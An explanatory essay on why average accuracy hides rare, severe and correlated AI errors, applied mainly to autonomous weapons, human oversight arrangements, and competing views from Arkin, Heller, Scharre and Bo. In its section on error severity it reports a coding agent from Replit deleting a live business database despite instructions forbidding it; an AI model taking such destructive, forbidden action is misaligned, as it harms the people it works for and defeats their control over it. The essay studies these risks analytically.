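# Average accuracy and rare catastrophic errors in comparing human and AI decisions

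## What an accuracy figure leaves out

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now read medical scans, steer cars and pick out military targets, work that until recently only people did. These systems are usually compared with people by average accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, which counts every mistake equally. A system can be more accurate on average and still more dangerous if its few mistakes are severe or affect many decisions at once. Engineers and military analysts disagree about whether this risk justifies keeping people involved in decisions that machines make better on average. They disagree most sharply about the use of lethal force.

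Most current AI systems use machine learning, which means they learn patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, grant that such systems may beat people on average, but argue that their remaining errors differ in kind from human errors and that some look plainly stupid to people. Average accuracy measures only how often a decider errs, so describing this difference requires an error profile, which also covers how severe the errors are, which cases they fall on and whether they occur together.

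### How bad the mistake is, and in which direction

The most obvious thing an accuracy figure leaves out is how severe each error is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) study AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as editing code or managing databases on their own. They point out that a success rate counts a harmless formatting error the same as a deleted file. In one of their cases, a coding assistant from the company Replit wiped a live business database even though its instructions forbade it.

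Rabanser and colleagues' safety score multiplies the probability that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. This is a simple form of expected harm, which is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Expected harm is a better measure than accuracy, but it is still an average. On this scale, an agent that does low-severity damage in 4% of its tasks gets the same score as one that does high-severity damage in 1%. The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic in the other 1% could look fine on average. They want to keep tail risk visible, meaning the chance and size of the rare, worst outcomes. The US Federal Aviation Administration addresses tail risk directly with a target, cited in the same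 paper, of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

A weapon can make two kinds of error. It can attack something it should have left alone (a false engagement) or fail to attack something it should have attacked (a missed target). Accuracy counts each as one mistake, which can give absurd results when real targets are scarce.

A high accuracy figure can hide catastrophic errors, as the example of the Patriot, a largely automated American air-defence missile system, shows. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Pentagon advisory board's count of nine ballistic missile attacks for Patriot batteries to counter and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war. Suppose that each attack and each sortie called for one decision, to fire or to hold. A Patriot force that never fired would have been right 99.98% of the time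 and would have let every missile through. A force that stopped all nine missiles but fired on one aircraft in a thousand would have been right 99.9% of the time and would have attacked 41 friendly aircraft.

Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 0.005%. The true rate per decision must have been higher, since most sorties would never have required a crew to decide whether to fire. Defense One (2015) cited the shootdowns when it warned that an autonomous weapon could perform perfectly 99.99% of the time and fail quite badly in the rest.

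### Which cases the errors fall on

An accuracy figure describes performance on the cases used to measure it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal decisions, gives the example of a model trained on overhead imagery of Houston that would do poorly over Russia or Germany, where the landscape differs. The model would still give confident answers there. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine a subtler case in which a system ranks a site as hostile because it closely resembles hostile sites from earlier conflicts, but an operator familiar with the area knows that it has since become a civilian supply point. Such errors are concentrated where conditions differ from those in the training examples, so a test that draws on the same examples will contain few of them.

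The figure also depends on what counts as one decision. Stadelmann and colleagues consider an inspection system that is right on 95% of single images and inspects large items that each need 30 images. If errors on different images are independent, the chance of at least one error per item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. If the system instead got either all 30 images of an item right or all 30 wrong, only 5% of items would have errors, though accuracy per image would still be 95%.

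Where errors fall matters again when a second decider is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes. That only works if the two fail on different cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), a comparison of people with image-recognition networks, uses a measure named error consistency, which captures how far two deciders are right and wrong on the same cases beyond what chance would produce. As *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) sets it out, the measure is a standard statistic, Cohen's kappa:

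κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two accuracies are p and q, chance agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The correction is large for good deciders. A person who is right 95% of the time and a machine that is right 98% of the time will agree on 93.2% of cases even if their errors are independent. A kappa of zero means that they agree only as often as chance predicts, and a kappa of one means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same cases.

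*Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) found that machine classifiers tended to make judgements more similar to those of other machines than to those of people, even when the machines had learned from different sets of labels. If that pattern holds widely, a second machine is a weaker check on the first than its accuracy suggests.

### Errors that come together

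Correlated errors are errors that tend to occur together, across cases or across deciders, rather than independently. In the extreme case, a shared fault (one defect or false input) makes many decisions wrong at once.

A group of people makes 10,000 decisions in a run and errs in 5% of them. The errors are independent, and each causes one unit of harm. A machine makes the same 10,000 decisions and errs in 2%, but in each run there is a 1% chance that a shared fault makes all 10,000 of its decisions wrong.

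| | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in a usual run | about 500 units | about 200 units |
| Harm in a bad run | rarely above 560 units | 10,000 units |
| Chance of a shared fault per run | none | 1% |
| Expected harm per run | 500 units | 298 units |

The machine's expected harm is 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 298, which is lower than the people's. It does better than the people in 99 runs out of 100, and its average accuracy over many runs, faults included, is about 97%, against 95% for the people. But its worst run does about twenty times as much harm as the people's usual one.

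A different machine might err independently in 2.98% of decisions, with no shared fault. It would have the same average accuracy and the same expected harm, 298 units, but it would rarely do more than 350 units of harm in any run. The two machines differ in whether their errors are correlated, which neither average shows. For the independent machine, one known error doesn't change the chance that any other decision is wrong. For the machine with the shared fault, one known error raises the chance that any other decision in the run is wrong from about 3% to about 35%, because the fault may have caused the error.

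The machine's lead in expected harm, 298 units against 500, is also less secure than it looks. A third of the machine's expected harm comes from one run in a hundred, so the total is sensitive to how likely that run is. The lead disappears if the probability of a fault is about 3.1% per run. It also nearly disappears if 10,000 simultaneous errors do three times the damage of 10,000 scattered ones, which raises the machine's expected harm to 498 units. Such a multiplier is plausible, because a hospital can absorb scattered mistakes that would overwhelm it in a single night, and a border force that fires on everything at once may start a war. If neither condition holds, the machine keeps its lead, and the choice depends on how much weight a rare disaster deserves against a frequent gain, which differs between decision rules.

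### How much a person can intervene

Human oversight is one way to limit the harm from a failing system. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before each action. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervising person stops it. Under full autonomy, no person can supervise the machine or step in while it acts. The arrangements differ in how long a failure can continue before someone corrects it, and therefore in how much harm the system can do in that time, which Scharre calls damage potential.

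Official American usage is a little looser. Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in weapons, a system counts as "human in the loop" if it engages only targets or target groups that a person has selected. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this includes a "fire and forget" missile, which guides itself to the target after launch. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term. The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons or require manual control of any weapon. There is no agreed international definition of an autonomous weapon.

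### Why lethal force makes the question pressing

A bank can reverse a wrong loan refusal, but no one can correct a machine's error after a missile crew has fired, so such errors are severe from the start.

War also brings in opponents who cause errors on purpose. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 listed jamming, spoofing (sending false signals) and decoys among the causes of weapon failure. An adversarial input is an object, image or move designed to make a machine err. In the example above, the shared fault occurs by chance in 1% of runs. An opponent who discovers the fault can trigger it when it will do the most harm, so the 1% figure no longer predicts how often it will occur.

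An accuracy figure also leaves out how many copies of a weapon an army buys. A software flaw in one weapon is likely to exist in every identical copy, so Scharre argues that militaries must add up the damage that all weapons of a type could do while operating at the same time. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. Most of these still depend on people. A typical strike by a single small drone takes a crew of three to six, and CSIS judges that no army has yet fielded a drone that is autonomous from end to end, though Russia has come closest.

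American policy is moving towards more autonomy. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* connects this step to a shift from costly conventional weapons to cheaper autonomous ones. When The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the command, it was still only a concept, with a path to its creation due by October 2027, but the Army had already ordered faster fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal year 2028. Two months after Hegseth's announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for work on the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare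 Command*).

### Four views

One view is that the more accurate decider should decide, because each error avoided may save a life. A 2018 US government paper leans this way when it claims that automated targeting can strike "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". A second view, held by Scharre among others, is that a person should stay involved to guard against the rare catastrophe, even if decisions are then somewhat slower or less accurate on average. A third is that we need not choose between person and machine, since deciders that make different mistakes can do better together than either does alone. A fourth is that the effort should go into making the machine itself safer, through testing, limits on where and how long it may operate, and built-in stops. Under Directive 3000.09, for example, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement as its operators intended must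 break it off or ask them for further input.

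## The case for letting the more accurate decider decide

Soldiers kill people by mistake in every war, usually a few at a time. The case for letting the more accurate decider decide starts from those deaths. It holds that each victim counts equally, whoever or whatever made the mistake, so a hundred civilians killed in separate human errors count the same as a hundred killed in a single machine failure. On this view, the decision should go to whichever of the two, human or machine, is expected to do less total harm.

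Suppose that soldiers in a long conflict wrongly kill 100 civilians a year in scattered incidents. An autonomous weapon would kill none in most years, but each year it has a 1-in-20 chance of a failure that kills 1,000. Its expected toll is 50 deaths a year, so over 20 years it would kill 1,000 people on average, while the soldiers would kill 2,000. Anyone who keeps the soldiers to avoid a possible massacre accepts about 1,000 more expected deaths. Some decision rules give extra weight to the worst outcomes and would allow that choice, but supporters of letting the more accurate decider decide object that such rules value a life differently depending on how many other people die at the same time.

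"More accurate" here means lower expected harm. That measure already counts severity, so a careful supporter would favour a system that errs rarely but terribly only if its expected harm were still lower. If the failure in the example killed 3,000 people, the weapon's expected toll would be 150 a year, and the same principle would favour the soldiers. Opponents who accept expected harm as the standard therefore need to do more than point out that machine errors are severe. They have to show that the severity makes the machine's expected harm higher than the humans', or that nobody can estimate it.

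### Arkin's soldier without fear

The best-known military version of the argument comes from Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. He hypothesized that machines with lethal autonomy could eventually behave more humanely than soldiers. He defines lethal autonomy as the ability to attack without a person starting or confirming the attack. The US Army Research Office supported part of his work.

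Much of the argument depends on self-preservation. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching man is armed may die by waiting, and so has a reason to shoot early. A robot doesn't, so its commander can order it to hold fire until the identification is more certain, and accept its loss if the man is armed. Waiting reduces mistaken shootings but increases missed targets, which is worthwhile when only a machine is at risk. It is less so when the robot is guarding people, because a missed target may kill them.

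Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than human eyes and ears, including radar that penetrates walls, and to be free of the fear and anger that push soldiers towards crimes. He adds that designers could avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit of reading new information as confirmation of what one already expects. He links this habit to the 1988 incident in which the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner.

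These are reasons why a machine could do better, but Arkin acknowledged that the work was at an early stage. His 117-page technical report, whose conclusions Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, describes its first steps as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The argument also covers only human causes of error. A robot that never panics may still mistake a tractor for a tank, and Arkin's list can't be used to estimate how often.

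### Heller's comparison with real soldiers

Critics of autonomous weapons often argue that machines will never follow international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, as well as people do. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, a 2023 law journal article, Kevin Jon Heller argues that these critics have in mind an idealised person who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps anger and fear in check and does what he intends, and he sets out to show that no such soldier exists.

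Heller begins with the principle of distinction, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. Critics say that applying it requires insight into other people's intentions, but Heller replies that it mostly requires recognising objects and behaviour. A uniform makes someone a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and raised hands or a white flag protect him even if the enemy suspects a trick. Machines are good at recognition, and Heller cites a Chinese system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about the same as humans. This is weak evidence about war, since product photographs contain no smoke, camouflage or people trying to deceive the camera.

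Heller concedes more on proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage. He accepts that machines will struggle to judge that advantage but sees no reason to think that soldiers judge it well either.

Heller's central example comes from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. A frightened mother runs after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. Heller grants that if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing explicit, a person is better equipped than a machine to understand the scene. He then imagines a more realistic soldier, a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours, has just lost a friend and is surrounded by fighting. The children are now fifteen-year-old boys. This soldier may well mistake the mother's fear for anger or fire by reflex, so Heller argues that being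 able to understand such a scene doesn't mean a soldier will do so in combat.

Heller then goes through the psychology. In one set of experiments, students and members of the public played a video game that showed men holding either guns or everyday objects, and mistakenly shot Black men more often than white men. American military cadets mistook tools for weapons more often after seeing pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. People who hold a gun themselves are more likely to see one in someone else's hand. Patriot operators gave too much weight to whatever they learned first about an aircraft, so misleading information harmed their judgments more when it came early in the aircraft's track than late. He also cites the general who investigated a 2021 American drone strike in Afghanistan that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The general blamed confirmation bias,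 saying the military expected a suicide attack from a car of that model in that place and the operators discounted signs that this was a different car.

Heller adds physical and emotional limits, for which he has figures:

| Limit | People studied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marksmanship | 2,000 US soldiers in simulated combat | A quarter fell short of the lowest qualifying grade, 23 hits out of 40 |
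| Lack of sleep | Norwegian military cadets | 59% were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants |
| Mental fatigue | Soldiers after a demanding 49-minute task | Wrongful shots rose by 16%, and by 33% in a later study with a different task |
| Anxiety | Experienced infantry | Shooting accuracy fell by 20 to 40% |
| Anxiety | Police officers | They shot almost one in five surrendering suspects |

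Heller finds little evidence that more training corrects people's biases. In a study of naval air-defence officers who had to judge the threat from approaching aircraft, the experienced officers showed the same biases as the trainees.

This evidence makes a strong case against the idealised soldier but a weaker one for the machine. Most of the figures come from simulations and laboratories, and none gives the rate at which soldiers in combat attack the wrong people. Heller's closest figure is an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, but a share of deaths can't be turned into an error rate without the number of decisions behind them.

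The 70% figure also complicates Heller's conclusion about targeting accuracy. Heller expects autonomous weapons to be far more precise than any weapon that relies on an operator's skill, and therefore to harm bystanders less. But hitting a chosen point precisely is different from choosing the right point. If a wedding is mistaken for a military target, a more precise missile is more likely to kill the guests. If misidentification is the main cause of civilian deaths, most of the possible gain has to come from better identification, which is where Heller has the least evidence about machines.

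He still wants people involved, but he argues that a supervisor who watches a weapon in real time has the same biases as a soldier and may also trust the machine too much or too little. He prefers what the engineer M.L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification", in which people choose the lawful targets and check that the weapon can handle the mission before the fighting starts, when they have time to think. This should make each human judgement better, but a mistake in certification carries over to every weapon and every attack that relies on it.

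Heller writes in his abstract that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons follow the law better than soldiers. The evidence in his article supports the more careful claim in his conclusion, that it is difficult to exclude the possibility that they eventually will.

Heller also raises the possibility that democratic voters may tolerate more wars if autonomous weapons spare both their own soldiers and foreign civilians. He finds this the most persuasive objection to such weapons, though he thinks it applies to most modern weapons. Expected harm depends on the number of wars as well as the deaths in each, so a weapon that halved civilian deaths per war but doubled the number of similar wars would save no civilians.

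### Scatter between people is error too

Heller's list is mostly about bias, meaning errors that lean in one direction. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein add a statistical argument about noise, which they define as unwanted scatter in judgements that ought to agree. When they had underwriters at an insurance company price the same cases, two underwriters' prices typically differed by 55%, while executives had expected about 10%. A program that always gives the same answer to the same input has no noise of this kind.

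The standard measure of error for numerical judgements is the mean squared error, the average of the squared distances from the truth. It splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors around that average. Each error is therefore the bias plus a deviation. Total error, measured as the average of the squared errors, equals squared bias plus squared noise, because the deviations average to zero and the cross term disappears. Reducing squared noise therefore lowers total error exactly as much as reducing squared bias by the same amount.

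Suppose that people and a machine each estimate how many civilians are inside large buildings:

- People: bias 0, noise 10, so the mean squared error is 0 + 100 = 100.
- Machine: bias −6, noise 2, so the mean squared error is 36 + 4 = 40.

The machine errs in the same direction nearly every time, but it still estimates a single building more accurately than the people do. Their only fault is that they disagree with one another, and this disagreement adds more error than the machine's bias does.

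The result changes if the estimates are added together. Over 100 buildings, the machine's total is about 600 people too low. The human estimators' errors, if they are independent, largely cancel, so their total is typically off by about 100. Kahneman and his co-authors reply that in most decisions errors don't cancel. An insurer that overcharges one customer and undercharges another loses on both. The same holds for most lethal decisions, since sparing an enemy fighter in one village doesn't make up for killing a civilian in the next. The formula supports the first view wherever harm adds up case by case. It is a poor guide where many decisions share one consequence, because it doesn't account for whether errors occur together.

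### The cost of waiting

A supporter of the first view can accept that a machine is imperfect and still want it in use soon. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made this argument about driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared a policy of allowing the cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled the results under hundreds of assumptions about how fast the cars would spread and improve. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these cases, and in some it saved over half a million more over several decades.

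In a country with 37,000 road deaths a year, self-driving cars that were 10% safer than human drivers and did all the driving would save 3,700 lives a year. Each year spent waiting for a better car would forfeit those lives. In practice, self-driving cars would replace existing ones gradually, so the early gains would be smaller. But using them on the road also provides the experience needed to make later versions safer, so waiting can lead to more deaths even in the long run.

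This forecast dates from 2017, before driverless cars had much of a crash record, and its results depend on the assumed rates of improvement. It also uses average deaths per mile, so a software fault that struck a whole fleet on one day would count only as a small rise in the average, as it would under the first view anyway. The argument is harder to apply to weapons. "10% safer" has a definite meaning for cars because road authorities know roughly how many people human drivers kill per mile, but no army publishes a comparable figure for its soldiers.

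### Bo's reply

In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Marta Bo (2025) centers her answer to Heller on the lack of statistics on human targeting errors. Without them, she argues, there is no baseline to compare autonomous weapons systems (AWS) with. States also haven't agreed on how much error they would tolerate, and armed conflict changes too quickly for anyone to assume that an accuracy rate from testing will hold.

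Bo's second objection is that the comparison treats human and machine decisions as separate, while the usual military plan is to combine them, with software proposing targets and officers approving them. Human assumptions enter the software when people label its training data or decide what should count as suspicious. A system might treat frequent changes of phone number as one sign of a combatant. The software then shapes what the officers see and choose. When a strike planned this way kills the wrong person, it may be impossible to say whether the error was human or mechanical, and one error can lead to another.

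This weakens Heller's contrast between biased soldiers and unbiased machines. Heller answers that programmers work in calmer conditions than soldiers. But a prejudice in a targeting model affects every decision the model informs, not just the decisions of one tired soldier.

Bo's first objection is harder to use against the first view than it seems, because it also applies to the claim that people are the safer choice. If nobody knows how often soldiers attack the wrong people, nobody knows that they do so less often than machines. The missing figures rule out confidence in either direction. Her second objection changes what a fair test would look like. An army could run the same mock engagements with soldiers alone, with the weapon alone and with the two together, and add up the harm in each case without having to decide who or what caused each error. The results would still come from a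 sample that might not resemble the next war.

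## The case for keeping a person as protection against rare catastrophes

Scharre, who set out the argument for keeping a person involved at length in 2016, worries about the occasions when an autonomous weapon fails and nobody is in a position to stop it. He assumes that the weapon can do its job lawfully under most conditions, and he grants that under normal conditions it may do better than people. The argument therefore doesn't depend on showing that people make fewer mistakes.

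### Equal accuracy, unequal damage

To control an autonomous machine, its operators need to predict what it will do, so that they use it only where it works, and they need a way to correct it when the prediction is wrong. Scharre defines a failure as a loss of this control, and risk as the probability of such a loss together with its consequences.

Damage potential is the harm an error could cause. It depends on how long it takes before a person can intervene and on how hazardous the task is, so a weapon carrying 2,000-pound bombs has more damage potential than one armed with a taser. A weapon's speed, range and ammunition supply determine how many wrong targets it can attack before anyone stops it.

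Scharre illustrates this with four weapons that destroy enemy radars. The two drones are hypothetical.

| Weapon | How it finds a target | Wrong strikes before a person can step in |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person fires it at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes | One, after which the crew can stop firing |
| Drone that asks for approval | It searches a wide area, but a person approves each target | One per approval |
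| Harpy, a loitering munition | It searches a wide area by itself for over two and a half hours | One per Harpy, though the crew may be unable to recall those already in the air |
| Fully autonomous drone | It searches by itself, perhaps for 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

All four could use the same sensor and targeting software. They would then recognise radars equally well, and a test of recognition would show no difference between them. But if the software began to mistake civilian radars for enemy ones, the autonomous drone could keep firing until it ran out of ammunition.

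Every copy would probably have the same fault, so twenty such drones with six missiles each could make 120 wrong strikes. Similarly, when eight American F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had missed the date line's effect on the software, even though everyone knew where the line was.

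Scharre contrasts this with human error. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make exactly the same mistake. This is plausible, but he gives no measurements, and soldiers who have had the same training or read the same false intelligence report may well make the same mistake.

A weapon can also do great harm without misidentifying anything. During a crisis, an autonomous drone on patrol might correctly recognise an enemy radar and destroy it when its commanders wanted no attack. The identification would count as correct in an accuracy test, but the strike could start a war. Supporters of human control often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer warning of American missiles to be a false alarm.

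### What an early stop is worth

In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, people err in 5% of cases and the machine in 2%, but in one run out of 100 a shared fault makes all the machine's decisions wrong. If a supervisor notices the fault after 500 decisions, stops the machine and hands the other 9,500 to people, the first 500 decisions cause 500 units of harm and people's errors on the rest add 475. The bad run then causes 975 units of harm instead of 10,000, and expected harm per run falls from 298 units to 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 975, or about 208.

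If the supervisor stops the machine after *n* decisions, the bad run costs 500 + 0.95*n* units:

| When the supervisor stops the machine | Harm in a bad run | Expected harm per run |
|---|---|---|
| After 500 decisions | 975 | 208 |
| After 2,000 decisions | 2,400 | 222 |
| After 4,000 decisions | 4,300 | 241 |
| Never | 10,000 | 298 |

The supervisor lowers expected harm even though the people who take over err more than twice as often as the machine usually does. They only have to be better than the machine while it is failing. Supporters of the first view, who care only about expected harm, therefore also have a reason to keep this supervisor.

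The table leaves out the harm from false alarms. A nervous supervisor who stops a healthy machine at the start of a run hands all 10,000 decisions to people, which adds about 300 units of harm. If this happened in more than about 30% of runs, it would cancel the reduction in expected harm from having a supervisor. The worst run would still be far less harmful than the worst run without one, so a rule that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might still favour the supervisor.

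This protection works only if the supervisor notices a failure in time. The supervisor has more than eight hours before the machine's 500th decision if it makes one a minute, but only 50 seconds if it makes ten a second. Scharre accepts this limit, saying that a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger in a driverless car "merely the illusion of control" at highway speed in dense traffic. He also accepts that a supervisor may notice a failure only after the first wrong strike. The Patriot batteries of 2003, for example, had human crews. He therefore describes the person as a fail-safe who limits the damage from a failure but can't always prevent it.

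A supervisor also needs a working link to the weapon. Armies want autonomy partly for places where the enemy jams communications, and nobody may be able to recall the weapon there. Keeping a person in control in such places could mean not using the weapon, or using a less capable one. Scharre asks militaries to weigh that disadvantage against the risk, but he offers no figures for either.

### Why such faults may be hard to avoid

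The 1% chance of a shared fault in the example is invented. If the true figure were one in a million, a supervisor would barely change the expected harm. Scharre's main reason for taking such faults seriously is normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed from the study of industrial disasters. It concerns systems that are both complex, so their parts can interact in ways nobody anticipated, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can react. Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems may be rare but are inevitable in the long run.

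The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaky seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but a valve that someone had left closed blocked their water, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it was closed. A relief valve then opened to let off steam and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators discovered the closed valve after eight minutes and the open relief valve after two hours and 20 minutes.

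Three Mile Island supports only half of Scharre's case. It shows how small faults can combine into a failure nobody foresaw, but the trained people in the control room didn't understand what was happening, and some of their corrections were wrong. Scharre draws the same lesson, that operators can't correct a system whose behaviour they don't understand. Stopping a weapon may be easier, however, unless it is defending people against an attack. A reactor core stays hot after the chain reaction ends and still needs cooling, while most weapons do no further harm once they stop firing.

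Software makes the complexity worse. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, which would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors at those rates. Most of them may be harmless, but engineers can't test every combination of conditions to find the ones that aren't. NASA did eliminate the errors in its space shuttle code, but it used teams of engineers on a program of only about 500,000 lines.

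An accident that is "inevitable in the long run" may still be unlikely over the number of runs an army plans. If the chance of a shared fault is 1% per run, the chance of at least one in 100 runs is 63%. If it is one in 100,000 per run, the chance over 100 runs is 0.1%. Only the higher rate should worry an army planning 100 runs. Normal accident theory doesn't provide the actual rate, and according to Scharre, engineers often can't predict it accurately in advance. Without that rate, nobody can compare expected harm, as the first view requires.

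The main opposing school studies high-reliability organisations. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts observed flight operations on American aircraft carriers, where crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with remarkably few serious accidents. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping checks and the freedom of junior sailors to halt operations when they see a danger. If the researchers are right, good organisation can keep even a complex, tightly coupled system safe for a long time. But much of that safety comes from people who notice small problems during the work. An army can organise the testing and launch of an autonomous weapon in the same way, but once the weapon is out of contact, nobody can notice a danger and stop it.

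Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, thinks that both schools look too late in the process. In *Machine Failing*, he traces accidents involving military software back to how armed forces acquire and develop it. When developers fix the requirements early and hear little from the people who will use the system, its flaws remain when it enters service. A supervisor may then have a display that hides the fault he is supposed to notice. Ding's finding makes it more important to work with operators early, both to prevent failures and to give a person a real chance to stop them.

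### Errors that people would not make

Machine learning is another reason to expect surprises. Stadelmann and colleagues compare training a model to fitting a curve through known points. The curve follows the true pattern well where the points are close together, but may stray far from it in a wide gap. The model still gives an answer there, and nothing in it marks that answer as a guess.

In one example, a language model reads that a surgeon, who is a boy's father, says he can't operate on the boy because the boy is his son. Asked who the surgeon is to the boy, the model answers that the surgeon is his mother. This is plainly wrong, but it was statistically likely because it is the right answer to a well-known riddle with similar wording, which appeared many times in the model's training data.

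Developers usually fix a model's parameters before they release it, so it doesn't learn from its mistakes in use. Given the same input, every copy may therefore repeat an error until someone intervenes, which is the kind of failure Scharre fears. A supervisor can at least notice an absurd error, but Stadelmann and colleagues also describe errors that are harder to spot. A system that looks for sharp departures from normal behaviour may miss a slow shift in how vehicles move around a town, even though the shift would worry an experienced analyst. No single output looks wrong, so a supervisor who watches only the system's alerts has no reason to intervene.

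Their military cases are hypothetical. Their account of how models learn explains why machine errors should differ from human ones, but it doesn't show that machine errors are more severe, or how often they occur. They also don't think that adding a supervisor is enough, because people who have no real part in a decision get bored and approve whatever the machine proposes. They recommend that soldiers and their AI system train together in realistic exercises, so the soldiers learn where the system is weak and developers can adjust it to the team.

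### How governments word the concern

American policy describes the problem much as Scharre does. He led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, and the 2012 version aimed to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. These include attacks on people or objects the operators didn't mean to target, and civilian harm beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. Because the directive covers consequences as well as probability, a very low failure rate isn't enough if each failure could do enormous harm. The directive sets no numerical limit for either.

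The directive in force in June 2026 dated from 2023, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A presidential memorandum that month ordered an update by 3 September, but it is unconfirmed whether a revised version exists. The Pentagon must also review the directive every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*.

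In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revision of its targeting doctrine that looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the document describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions. The change would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. On Scharre's account, this would raise the potential for damage even if the AI's accuracy stayed the same, because a failure could continue until someone noticed it. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

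International rules are further off. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop". In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a treaty, using elements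 the expert group had already drafted.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons would address the first of Scharre's two conditions for control, that operators can foresee what the weapon will do. It wouldn't secure the second, because a weapon predictable in nearly all conditions can still fail where no one can stop it.

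## The case for combining deciders that make different mistakes

A person who is right 95% of the time adds nothing to a machine that is right 98% of the time if each can only answer yes or no, and both answers are equally common and equally reliable. Whenever the two disagree, the machine is more likely to be right, so the best rule is to follow it every time.

If two people, working separately, both disagree with the machine, they are either both right or both wrong. Each person is right 95% of the time, so if their errors are independent, they are both right 361 times as often as they are both wrong ((0.95/0.05)² = 361). The machine is right 98% of the time, or 49 times as often as it is wrong, so the odds favour the people by about seven to one. A majority vote of the three would be right 99.6% of the time, even though each person is less accurate than the machine.

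The third view is based on the idea of an ensemble, which combines the judgements of several deciders into one. The person is there to supply information that the machine lacks, whereas Scharre's fail-safe is meant to stop a machine that has already gone wrong.

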